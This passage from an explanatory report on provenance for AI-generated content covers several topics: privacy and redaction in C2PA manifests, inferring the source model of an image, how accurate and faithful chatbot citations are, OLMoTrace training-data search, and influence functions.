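The fear is realistic, because researchers have proposed such systems. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) describes a way to embed user-identifying information in generated content, so that investigators can trace it when they detect misuse. The goal is to stop harmful content, but a government that considers satire harmful could use the same mechanism to identify the people who make it.

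A record can identify someone without containing a name. A stranger learns nothing from a watermark that holds a random number, but the company that issued the number may have a log connecting it to an account, and a court or the police may be able to demand that log. Using the same number for all of a person's pictures would be worse, since anyone with the detector could group them. Looking up a record also reveals to the database's operator that somebody is interested in that picture.

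The most widely supported reply is to separate information about how a work was made from information about who made it. WITNESS has urged standard-setters to focus on how works are made. The EU guidelines take the same position and give information about a file's creator as an example of what companies should not process for marking and detection. California's act distinguishes system provenance data from "personal provenance data", which its detection tools may not disclose. C2PA removed the fields for people from its core standard, which fits this approach.

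This separation only partly solves the problem for a source trail, because the trail has to include some names. The watercolour's artist probably wants to be named, and a remix history needs some way to identify whoever made each version. A pseudonym or a profile link is often enough. Ana could appear as "riverbird" in Ben's file, and a viewer could still follow the chain.

A manifest can include the user's name, their prompts and small previews of their reference images. If someone uploads a photo of their child as a reference for a cartoon, a badly designed app could publish a preview of that photo inside the cartoon's file. Before exporting a file, software should ask the user's permission to include their name, a private prompt or a preview, because every remix that keeps the manifest also copies that information.

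Redaction removes information that is already in a manifest. C2PA lets the next app in the chain delete an assertion from an earlier manifest and note the deletion in its own. The earlier signature remains valid because it covers the hash of the deleted assertion, not the text. A viewer can see that something is missing, but not what it was. Apps can add random data before hashing so that nobody can test guesses against the hash. The standard does not allow redaction of the list of actions or the hard binding. Redaction does not change copies already in circulation, and it can hide a source as easily as it can protect a person. For example, Ben's app could use it to delete Ana's entry for the watercolour.

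#### One mark for every use of AI

Another objection is that a yes-or-no mark puts every use of AI in the same category. Under the EU guidelines, content that mixes human and AI work counts as synthetic, so a photographer who uses AI to remove a person from a picture needs the same kind of mark as someone who generates the whole scene. The problem is worse for text, because the chatbot adds the watermark as it writes. Someone who asks it to fix the grammar in their own essay may get back a marked essay, although the guidelines don't require a mark for grammar fixes.

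WITNESS has argued that viewers need to know how human and AI work combine in a piece of media. A manifest can record this with source types, a list of edits and regions of the picture, but a one-bit watermark can't. This is a strong reason to use a watermark as a pointer to a stored manifest.

### Inferring the source when no record survives

If a picture has no manifest, no watermark and no match in a database, the picture itself is the only evidence left, but it is often enough to identify the model. Zhao, Kerner and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation*, studied generators that build pictures token by token, each using a fixed "codebook" of image tokens. They trained a network to convert a picture back into the model's internal representation, then measured how close the result was to the codebook entries. Pictures from the model were much closer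 than photographs or pictures from other models. The method detected close to 100% of generated pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of others.

This works on unmarked pictures already online, but it needs access to parts of the model, which companies with closed models don't share. It also doesn't reveal the prompt or any reference image.

Recovering the inputs is harder, because many different inputs can lead to much the same picture. Open-source tools such as CLIP Interrogator take a picture and generate a prompt that would probably produce something similar. That prompt may help someone learn the style, but it isn't evidence of what the picture's creator typed.

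Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics*, got much closer by preparing the input in advance. Their system has an encoder *E* that makes almost invisible changes to the user's picture *I* before the generator *G* receives it. A decoder *D*, trained together with the encoder, then reconstructs the input from the output:

output = G(E(I)), and recovered input = D(output)

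To check the answer, the system runs the recovered input through the encoder and generator again and compares the new output with the picture in question. The average difference was between 2.65 and 13.28 for pictures the system had made, and at least 33 for real photographs and pictures from other generators. With a threshold of 20, the test made no mistakes.

The recovered inputs were recognisable but not exact, averaging 0.86 against the originals on a standard similarity scale where 1 means identical. When the researchers trained networks to reverse the generators without first preparing the inputs, the networks recovered only the approximate style. Most of the success therefore came from the hidden changes rather than from clues that any generated picture would contain.

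The generators in these experiments, Pix2Pix and CycleGAN, are also much simpler than the one Ana used. They translate one picture into another with the same layout, such as a building plan into a façade, so the output preserves much of the input. A style reference may contribute only colours and brushwork to a picture whose layout comes from the prompt, so the decoder has less information to use. Lin and colleagues don't report results for recompressed or resized pictures either, which are the files most likely to have lost their manifests.

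If the method did carry over to modern generators, the watercolour's artist could ask the service to reconstruct the reference image from the poster alone. But the service would have to run every upload through the encoder before generation, when it still has the original file and could log it. The method would mainly be useful as a backup when the log is gone or a party to a dispute doesn't trust it.

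## Linking generated text to the documents it used

A log of the web pages the chatbot read for the heron paragraph doesn't show which page supports which sentence, because the model reads the pages together and writes new sentences from them and from what it learned in training.

### From the question to the link

Chatbots that cite web pages work roughly like this:

1. The model decides whether to search. If it doesn't, there is nothing to cite.
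2. It writes one or more search queries, usually much shorter than the user's question.
3. The software fetches pages, splits them into chunks and gives each chunk an identifier.
4. The software puts the chunks in the prompt. The model writes the answer and adds, after a claim, the identifier of a chunk that supports it.
5. The interface looks up the address behind each identifier and shows a numbered link.

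The model predicts the identifier in step 4 much as it predicts the words around it, so a link is a prediction of the source rather than a record of which document the model used.

Sources can be lost at several of these steps. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers to mental health questions, the model gpt-5.4-mini searched the web in 50.3% of 380 requests. The answers it wrote without searching averaged over 1,300 characters and had no citations. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 people, including logs of what the chatbots searched for and found. When they searched, ChatGPT collected an average of about 43 pages per question and DeepSeek about 14. DeepSeek cited 34.1% of the pages it found, Claude 19.9%, ChatGPT 13.3% and Grok 1.8%.

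Developers also differ in how they produce quotations. According to Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI*, Claude by default cites chunks selectively. Its Citations feature makes citation more consistent and copies the cited chunk into the output word for word, so the quotation always matches the source. Pleias, which makes small open-source models, has the model write the quotation in the same pass as the answer. The quotation can be any length, but it isn't fully guaranteed to match the source. A developer could catch most mismatches by searching the source for the quotation before displaying it.

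Citing the right passage seems to be harder for models than citing the right document. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), models reliably named the relevant document but did much worse at marking the exact passage. A reader who gets only a link to a forty-page report has to search it for the supporting sentence.

Some systems write the answer first and look for supporting pages afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that such citations can't reflect how the model arrived at its answer. These citations may still help a reader check a fact.

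### Three tests of a citation

A developer who wants to know how good the links are has to ask three separate questions:

- Does the cited page support the sentence? Wallat and colleagues call this correctness.
- Did the page affect what the model wrote? They call this faithfulness.
- Does every sentence that needs a source have one?

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures that cover support and coverage:

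citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support / sentences that need a source

citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

Suppose the user asks for a fuller answer about the herons, and the software also finds a bird charity's page. The new paragraph has five sentences and six citations:

| Sentence | Pages cited | Citations that support it | Fully supported? |
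| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This year's nest count | Newspaper | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| Opening date of the treatment works | Water authority | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| Cleaner water brought the herons back | Newspaper, water authority | 0 of 2 | No |
| Herons usually nest in colonies | Bird charity | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| Herons start nesting in late winter | Bird charity | 1 of 1 | Yes |

Recall is 4/5, or 80%, and precision is 4/6, or 67%. Liu and colleagues also combine the two into a single score, the harmonic mean, which is 73% here.

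Either measure is easy to improve on its own. If the chatbot dropped both links after the sentence about cleaner water, precision would rise to 100%, but the sentence would be no better supported. If it cited all three pages after every sentence, recall would stay at 80% and precision would fall to 4/15, or 27%.

A citation that supports only part of a sentence can still count towards precision. If one sentence gave both the nest count and the opening date, with a link to a page for each, Liu and colleagues would count both links, because the two pages together support the whole sentence, though neither does alone.

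They also require a source for every statement about the outside world, even an obvious one, because what is obvious to one reader may be news to another. This is strict, but a looser rule would need someone to decide what everybody knows. Wallat and colleagues describe the opposite fault, unnecessary citations. When asked how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma, a model attached three citations to the book's title, which the user had already supplied, and none to the answer, "three months". Unnecessary citations can raise a precision score without helping anyone.

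Neither measure shows whether the model used the page or whether a sentence is true, since the newspaper may have miscounted the nests.

### Did the model use the page?

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the software retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and helped to cause it. They worry about post-rationalisation, in which the model produces an answer from its parameters and then attaches a page that seems to match. For example, someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the software retrieves one page that names Berlin as the capital and another that praises the city's nightlife. If the answer cites the first page, a reader can't tell whether the model relied on it. A citation to the nightlife page was probably added just because that page contains the word "Berlin".

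To look for this, the researchers tested Command R+, which Cohere trained to write cited answers, on questions that people had typed into Google. After the model answered, they took a phrase, typically two to four tokens long, for which it had cited a document. One such phrase was "Emperor penguin". They added the phrase to a different document and asked the question again with the altered document in the prompt. The phrase alone is not evidence, so a model that relied on evidence should not have cited the altered document for it.

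The model cited the planted phrase 12% of the time (116 of 936 cases) when the phrase was in a random document. The share rose to 57% when the phrase was in a document that was relevant to the question but that the model had not cited before, and to 55% when the model had earlier cited the document for something else.

The paper's abstract presents this result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which overstates it because the figure comes from one model and from documents that the researchers had altered. It is also not so strange to cite a relevant page about large penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin". Still, the experiment shows that a model can cite a document because it contains a matching phrase, even if nothing in the document supports the claim.

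van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found something similar inside a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used activation patching, which means replacing some of a model's internal values with those from another run to see which parts control a behaviour. The model's decision to add a citation relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same name appeared in the answer and the document. Larger models may do better, but nobody can tell by reading the links.

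#### Removing a page to see what changes

The direct way to test whether a page influenced an answer is to delete it from the prompt, generate the answer again and compare. *ProvenAI* (2026) scores this influence separately from whether the answer is correct and whether the citations match the expected documents. Creative Commons estimates that attributing an answer to individual passages could take hundreds of reruns, so researchers use shortcuts. AttriBoT removes large blocks of text first, then examines smaller pieces of the blocks that affected the answer. ContextCite reruns the model with random subsets of the sources and uses the results to predict the effect of each source.

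Removing one page at a time can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the newspaper report and the water authority's page both give the opening date of the treatment works. If the developer deletes either page, the date stays in the generated text because the other page still has it. Each page appears to contribute nothing, although the model may have needed one of them.

Shapley values, a method that OpenMined is trying out for this purpose, deal with the problem by averaging each page's contribution over different combinations of pages. Here the calculation is short:

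- Adding the newspaper to an empty prompt makes the date appear, a contribution of 1.
- Adding it when the water authority's page is already there changes nothing, a contribution of 0.
- The average is ½, and by the same reasoning the water authority's page also gets ½.

But if the model already knew the date from training, both pages get 0, although a link to either would still support the sentence.

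### What measurements of citation quality found

Liu and colleagues ran one of the first large tests of citations in AI-generated answers in early 2023. They sent 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that write answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. 34 trained annotators compared the sentences in the answers with the cited pages. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (precision). Perplexity had the highest recall at 68.7%, while YouChat had only 11.1%. Bing Chat had the highest precision at 89.5%.

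Annotators also rated how helpful the answers seemed, and the engines with the least accurate citations got the best ratings. Four engines are too few to establish a pattern, but copying is a plausible explanation. The engines with accurate citations tended to copy or closely paraphrase the pages, so the pages supported the engines' text even when it didn't answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, for example, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution.

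#### News questions in 2025

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much broader test with the BBC, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In the test, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem of some kind in 45%, and a significant sourcing problem in 31%.

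"Sourcing problems" include more than low precision, such as answers with no links and unverifiable claims to have used a source. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for Copilot and Perplexity. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it used attributions such as "according to CBC News" but linked to another outlet or gave no link. The method may have encouraged this, because the questions asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Gemini often seems to have named the broadcaster without using its material.

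Perplexity tended to list more sources than its answers referred to. Asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, it listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. One of the others was a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle calls such links "ceremonial citations".

#### Results from 2026

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums to ten search-enabled models from five companies, then downloaded the cited pages. They scored 761,495 citations with a language model whose judgements agreed well with those of human annotators. The answers misrepresented the cited page in 30.6% of the citations, for a precision of about 69%. That is no better than the 2023 average, but the questions and scoring methods differ, and the models tested are no longer the newest.

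The best model was at 12.3% and the worst at 44.9%. Most citations were either fully supported or not supported at all.

Seo and colleagues also checked whether the type of source suited the question, since a personal blog may be fine for cooking but poor for medicine. They found that 27.1% of all citations failed this check. The models that reported their sources accurately were often not the ones that chose suitable sources. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources in only 8.0% of cases but misrepresented its sources in 42.3%, while the figures for Claude Haiku were 30.1% and 12.3%. Differences between companies explained 88% to 96% of the variation in quality, which suggests that a developer who switches to a larger model with the same search system will gain little.

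Readers see whole answers, so small error rates add up. Claude Sonnet misrepresented its source in 13.1% of citations, with an average of 12.7 citations per answer. If errors were independent and every answer had that many links, the share of answers with at least one such error would be

1 − (1 − 0.131)^12.7 ≈ 83%

The measured share was 62.9%, so the errors must cluster in some answers. That is still more than half.

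Two studies of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results seem to disagree about how often the cited pages support the text. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) broke the overviews into 98,020 claims and found that 89% were consistent with the cited pages, 7% appeared in none of them, and 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page. *Does the Citation Matter?* (October 2026), which covered medical questions, found that citations supported only 47.1% of the statements the researchers could score. Another 20.8% of all statements were factual but had no citation. Counting those as unsupported, as citation recall does, lowers the supported share to about 33%.

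Part of the gap probably arises because the first team checked each claim against every page cited in the overview, while the second checked each statement against only the citations attached to it. A citation attached to the wrong statement fails only the second check. The topics and the automatic judges also differed.

Amani and colleagues found that the citation right after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the chatbot and the setting. Other links in the same answer supported some of the rest. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims matched a page that the chatbot had found but not cited. For roughly 15% to 20% of claims, the researchers found no source among the pages. These claims probably came from training, and they were the least accurate, averaging 2.84 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.47 for ChatGPT claims that the adjacent link supported.

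Claims that match uncited pages are the easiest to fix, because the software already had the page. A service could run the same kind of check before displaying an answer, then add the missing link or flag the sentence. The check would add expense and slow the answer down, and the automatic judge would sometimes be wrong.

### How links disappear afterwards

A correct citation can be lost before a report is finished. In many research tools, several AI agents now search and take notes while an orchestrator writes the report. In an example from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a researcher agent's note cited a 1992 Berkshire shareholder letter, and the orchestrator paraphrased the note without the citation. In another, a report stated that a billion-dollar investment by PwC equalled about 0.5% of annual fee income. The cited press release supported the billion-dollar figure, but the percentage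 came from other documents, including a LinkedIn post, that the agent had not cited. Both errors would be easier to prevent if agents passed claims to each other as structured entries with sources attached, instead of as prose.

Pages also go offline. In the tests by Seo and colleagues, 2.1% to 15.5% of citations, depending on the model, led to pages that wouldn't open. One model cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, an excellent source, but readers couldn't check it because the address had shut down months earlier. A complete trail includes a stored copy of the page, which would solve this.

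When people paste an answer as plain text, they lose its links. A "copy" button could save some of them by writing the page titles and addresses as ordinary text below the answer.

Rewriting causes more trouble because the links may remain but no longer support the text. For example, if the user asks the chatbot to shorten the paragraph, it might merge the nest count and the opening date into "Herons returned after the new treatment works opened", followed by both links. Each page supported its original sentence, but the new one suggests a cause that neither page mentions. A service that carries links over from a draft should therefore check them against the new sentences. If the user rewrites the text in another program, no service can do this, and someone would have to search for the sources again.

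### Can retrieval restore provenance and pay authors?

Some publishers saw retrieval as a complete solution. Loukides and O'Reilly (2023), in *Copyright, AI, and Provenance*, argued that nobody can connect a model's output to its training data, but that retrieval links the answer to the documents in the prompt. For example, if O'Reilly Media's system reproduces currency-conversion code from one of the company's technical books or courses, the company can name the source and pay the programmer a royalty. Loukides and O'Reilly accepted that it may be hard to say how much each document contributed, and that much of the connecting language would come from the model.

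The proposal is most convincing for a closed library like O'Reilly's, where the company chooses which documents the software can search and knows who wrote them. It also holds up as a claim about record-keeping, since any service can log the documents it puts in a prompt.

Services that can link their answers to web pages have often not done so. In a study by Strauss and colleagues, Google's Gemini wrote 34% of its answers without fetching anything, and OpenAI's GPT-4o 24%. Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of answers. Perplexity's Sonar read about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. These models are old now, but 2026 data from Amani and colleagues show that services still use pages without citing them.

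Even when the right page is in the prompt, a model can draw on its parameters instead and still cite the page. Instructing it to use only the supplied documents makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Loukides and O'Reilly were therefore too optimistic when they wrote that a retrieval-based answer no longer consists of words detached from their sources.

Payment also requires a rule about what earns money, and Creative Commons describes schemes that use different rules. Perplexity's Comet Plus pays participating publishers when someone visits their content, an answer cites it or an agent acts on it. Index by Parallel uses Shapley values. ProRata bases payments on attribution but has not published its method, so outsiders can't judge its accuracy.

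The choice of rule would change who gets paid for the heron paragraph:

- If every fetched page earns money, the newspaper and the water authority are paid, and so is any page that the chatbot read and ignored.
- If every citation earns money, both are also paid for the unsupported sentence about cleaner water. The company would save money by citing less.
- If influence earns money, the water authority may get nothing for the opening date, because the model already had it from training.

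Paying for fetched pages is the crudest of these rules but the easiest to audit, because it requires only a log. Paying for influence sounds fairest, but the payments depend on estimates that publishers can't check without access to the model.

Regulators have so far not asked for payment, but in June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to take steps to attribute its search content clearly and accurately, and to explain its methods to users.

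None of these schemes traces generated text back to the people whose work the model learned from, such as those who wrote the texts behind the chatbot's original remark about colonies.

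## Matching generated text to training documents

The chatbot fetched no page for its remark that herons usually nest in colonies, but anyone with the whole training set can search it for the same words. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation, has offered this search for its OLMo language models since April 2025. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe the tool in *OLMoTrace*. The user presses a button below an answer, and a few seconds later the software highlights passages that appear word for word in the training data and lists documents that contain them.

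### How the search works

The institute first builds an index called a suffix array. It has an entry for every word in the training set, consisting of that word and everything after it, and the entries are in alphabetical order. Suppose the whole training set is three sentences:

- Rooks usually nest in colonies near farms.
- Most herons usually nest in tall trees.
- The town lies near the river.

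These have 20 words, so the index has 20 entries, from "colonies near farms" to "usually nest in tall trees".

Suppose the model writes "Herons usually nest in colonies near the river." The software takes each word as a starting point and looks up the rest of the sentence from there. From the second word, it looks up "usually nest in colonies near the river". The index doesn't contain this phrase, which would fall between "usually nest in colonies near farms" and "usually nest in tall trees". Because the index is alphabetical, the entry with the longest shared opening must be one of these two neighbours. The first shares five words and the second shares three, so a single lookup finds the longest match from that word.

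After repeating this for all eight words, the software drops any match that lies inside a longer one. Three remain:

| Match | Subject of the training sentence | Word frequencies multiplied together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| herons usually nest in | Herons | 0.00005 |
| usually nest in colonies near | Rooks | 0.000005 |
| near the river | A town | 0.0005 |

The last column measures how distinctive each match is by giving the product of its words' frequencies. "Usually" makes up 2 of the 20 words, so its frequency is 0.1, and "herons" has a frequency of 0.05. Long matches with rare words get the smallest products. The software keeps the matches with the smallest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, rounded up. Here it keeps only the match from the sentence about rooks.

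The real system works with tokens instead of words, and a match can't run past the end of a sentence or begin or end partway through a word. For each match it keeps, the software fetches up to ten documents, picking ten at random if there are more. It ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents higher for sharing rare words with the query, which here is the user's question plus the answer. It then highlights the matches in three shades, using the strongest for those whose documents rank as most relevant.

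The software also merges overlapping matches into one highlight. In a longer answer, it might keep all three matches above and would then highlight the whole sentence about herons, even though the claim that herons nest in colonies appears nowhere in the training set.

### Size, speed and relevance

The training set of OLMo 2 32B, the largest model the tool supported at launch, has 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. These totals include the examples used to train the model to follow instructions.

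The search is fast because each step halves the part of the index still to check. Twenty entries take at most five steps, and the real index takes about 40. The institute splits the index into 12 parts, and each step needs two disk reads, so every token in the answer costs

40 × 2 × 12 = 960 reads

The institute's disks can perform up to 80,000 reads per second, enough to process a 100-token answer in 1.2 seconds. For 98 real conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and fetching the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds on a machine without graphics processors.

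To check whether the documents were relevant, a human expert scored the top five for each conversation from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. The developers then had GPT-4o score the documents and used its ratings, which mostly agreed with the expert's (a correlation of 0.73), to tune the system. By GPT-4o's scores, the final version averaged 1.82 for the first document and 1.50 for the top five. Only 55% of the top five scored 2 or 3, so users will often open a document that is off topic or too general. The scale also measures only the topic, so a document could score 3 and still contradict the answer.

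### Checking facts, errors and copying

In *Going beyond open data*, the institute's announcement of the tool, Liu (2025) recommends using it to check facts, provided users confirm that the documents come from trustworthy sources. When OLMo wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found ten documents with the same words. Most documents from the main training stage include the address of the original web page, so users can see who published the claim.

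The highlighted words may be only part of the claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, gives the example of a biography of the singer Celine Dion in which one match ends at "when she won the 1988" and the next begins with "Eurovision Song Contest". Neither match contains the whole fact, so the user has to open a document and read the sentence there.

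The tool can also help developers find the cause of an error. OLMo's 13-billion-parameter version gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, but its main training data stopped in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the later date in examples from the final training stage, and the institute removed such dates from the data for its 32-billion-parameter model. This is a strong case because the developers knew the correct date and the matching documents contained the same wrong date that the model gave.

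Some matches are stronger evidence of copying than others. OLMo correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and one line of its calculation, which works out a value of 210, appears word for word in the training data. Liu concludes that the model could easily have memorised that line, but the match doesn't cover the rest of the solution. In a Tolkien-style story, the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" matched a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The phrase is also a famous line from the film of *The Hobbit*, so the fan fiction is probably one of many pages that contain it.

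### What a match proves

A match proves that the training data contains those words in that order. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matching documents as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it.

Common phrases can match training documents on unrelated topics. Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026), in *InfiniSearch*, asked OLMo 2 about vicarious trauma, the distress that can come from working with trauma victims. The answer listed symptoms "such as anxiety, depression, burnout". OLMoTrace found parts of that wording in documents about nicotine and caffeine, doctors' mental health and perfectionism, which would teach a reader nothing about vicarious trauma.

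#### How long a match has to be

Longer matches are better evidence of copying. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, rebuilt the OLMoTrace search as an open-source program because the institute had released only part of the code. They ran it on three models with public training data, including OLMo 3, whose index is 52 terabytes. They had checked that their test prompts were not in the training data, but the prompts still shared runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average, and the longest shared run was 49 tokens. They therefore count a match as probable copying only if it is at least 50 tokens long, although they have not calibrated that threshold for their own setting.

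When the researchers prompted the models with everyday sentences, 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs contained a match of 50 tokens or more. The figure was 1.4% to 2.8% with sentences closer to the training material, and 9.0% to 13.6% when the prompt was the first 50 tokens of a training document. These were base models, which only continue a text, and chatbots may copy more often or less often. If the pattern holds for chatbots, most of what OLMoTrace highlights in an ordinary answer will be too short to show copying.

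Even a long match may not identify a single source. In OLMo 3's data, the first 50 tokens of a typical long match occurred between 18 and 71 times, depending on the type of prompt. Many of the longest matches were licence notices, code and other boilerplate that thousands of people reuse. OLMoTrace shows at most ten documents per match and doesn't look for the earliest, so the top result may be a copy.

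The location of a match matters too. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on OLMo 2's answers to moral dilemmas. Few words matched, and of those that did, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% were in the decision. The highlights would therefore explain very little about why the model judged an action wrong.

#### Changed words

Paraphrase defeats the search because changing a single word breaks a match in two. Renaming variables, as programmers often do, has the same effect in computer code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* tested this on 100,000 snippets by replacing some of the names with random strings. The score was the average of 1/rank, so a system gets 1 for ranking the true source first and ½ for ranking it second. On 60-token fragments, OLMoTrace scored 0.44, while the researchers' own method, which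 compares overall similarity first and small fingerprints of the code second, scored 0.90. The gap may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers apparently left half of the snippets unaltered when testing their own method. OLMoTrace did better on 7-token fragments, which rarely contain a renamed variable.

If a chatbot reworded an argument from Smith (1975), an obscure author, a scholar who used the chatbot's version would probably find no match for Smith's sentences.

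### Searching for related wording

Ruckdeschel and colleagues built InfiniSearch to get around this problem, using the same index of OLMo 2's training data. A language model suggests terms related to the query, such as "compassion fatigue" for "vicarious trauma". The software then searches for documents that combine these terms, and a small ranking model sorts the results by how well they fit the query.

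To compare InfiniSearch with OLMoTrace, the researchers split one paragraph of the vicarious trauma answer into eleven claims and searched for each. When they added OLMoTrace's documents to InfiniSearch's ranking, the highest-ranked one averaged about 85th across the claims, and none ranked above 46th. The top InfiniSearch documents generally supported the claims, though some results were off-topic, including a page about concussion that ranked 20th for one claim. The test covered only one answer and used InfiniSearch's own ranking model, so the result is promising but doesn't establish a reliable advantage.

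The search is also slow. On a collection of 33 billion tokens, less than a hundredth the size of OLMo 2's training set, the first stage typically took 33 seconds per query.

A page found this way is weaker evidence of the answer's source than a long exact match, because a search for pages about vicarious trauma will find some whether or not they affected the model. The page could still help a reader check a fact or help the scholar find Smith.

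### Influence functions

Influence functions try to estimate the effect of a document instead of its overlap with the answer. They ask how the model's prediction would change if developers had trained it without that document. Retraining a large model for every document is impossible, so researchers approximate the result from the finished model:

influence of document *d* on answer *a* ≈ g(a) · H⁻¹ · g(d)

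As in the training formula, g is the slope of the error, calculated separately for the document and the answer. If the two slopes point the same way, a training step that improved predictions of the document also made the answer more likely. Dividing by H, which describes how sharply the error curves, gives less weight to parameters that the rest of the training data tightly constrains.

An example with two parameters shows why H matters. Suppose the answer's slopes are (3, 1), document A's are (2, 0) and document B's are (0, 4). Without H, A scores 3 × 2 = 6 and B scores 1 × 4 = 4. If the curvature is 3 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, A's score falls to 6/3 = 2 while B's stays at 4, making B the more influential document. For billions of parameters, researchers can only approximate H, so some rankings will be wrong. The formula also assumes that training has brought the error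 to its minimum, but developers rarely train that far.

#### The cost

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) report in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that ranking all the training data for one question takes about as much computation as the original training. They therefore sampled 5 million documents and examined 80 questions for each of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

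Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, covered a full training set of 160 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's slopes to 65,536 numbers and stores them, so they don't have to be recalculated for each new question. The stored numbers took up 87 terabytes. OLMo 2's training set is nearly 30 times larger than the one they covered.

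#### What the largest studies found

The documents that most influence an answer often don't contain it. Ruis and colleagues searched the 500 most influential documents for each question. They found the answers to factual questions 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, but almost never found the answers to mathematical questions. The influential documents for those questions tended to demonstrate the method instead, for example with code that calculates the slope of a line. Ruis and colleagues also describe an earlier study of models with up to 50 billion parameters, which found that larger models draw on documents with a more abstract connection to the output.

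Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, which matches text only by its words. BM25's top ten results included a passage stating the fact for 84.5% of facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. When the researchers gave the model one extra training step on each passage, the probability of the right answer rose by an average of 2.11% for TrackStar's passages and 0.83% for BM25's.

Some of TrackStar's results make sense after a little thought. For a prompt about the native language of a man named van Sheltema, it returned a passage saying he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. Other results are stranger. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of "Présent", one of the top passages was a website notice that repeated "only available in English" over and over.

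None of this shows that the estimates are correct. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested them by training small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. On average, the examples rated influential were relevant. But for facts learned from Wikipedia, only 19% of the sentences ranked in the top ten for influence mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. The researchers warn that using these scores to pay authors or assign blame could be unfair.

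Checking by retraining takes a lot of computing time even for small models, about 5,700 graphics-processor hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) taught models invented facts, so that the researchers knew every source, and found that redundant and distracting documents made attribution less accurate. A widely repeated fact, such as where herons nest, would probably be especially hard to trace.

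Influence functions look more useful for whole categories of text. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study of where OLMo 3 learned to reason about people's feelings and intentions. The researchers sampled 5.68 million of 1.26 billion documents and added up the influence scores for each category. Literature and other writing about personal relationships stood out. When the researchers made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, its score on a test of social reasoning fell further than when it unlearned literary documents chosen at random. But the sample covered less than 0.5% of the documents, so a particular author's work would almost certainly be missing from it.

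### Who can search the training data

Both approaches need the training data, which the developers of most leading models don't release. OLMo 3 is one of the few models released in full, and it works with OLMoTrace, according to the announcement quoted by the software developer Willison. Barmina and colleagues had to exclude even most models with public parameters. Ruckdeschel and colleagues add that publishing training data, or letting the public search it, could expose non-commercial projects to lawsuits.

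A company with a closed model could still run the search itself without publishing its whole training collection. OLMoTrace works for any model whose provider has the data, and it shows about 80 tokens around each match. Indexing OLMo 3's data took Barmina and colleagues 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours, which a large company could easily manage. The harder problem is that the excerpts would reveal what the company trained on, including copyrighted text and personal information, and its lawyers may object to that even if authors welcome it.

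Developers can avoid the search by changing how they train the model. *DebugLM* adds provenance tags to the training data so that the model learns to identify where its answers come from. The model's accuracy in doing so averaged more than 95% across the datasets tested. A dataset tag would help a developer find the source of an error, but it would not identify the author of a page about herons.

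## Tracing a generated image to training images

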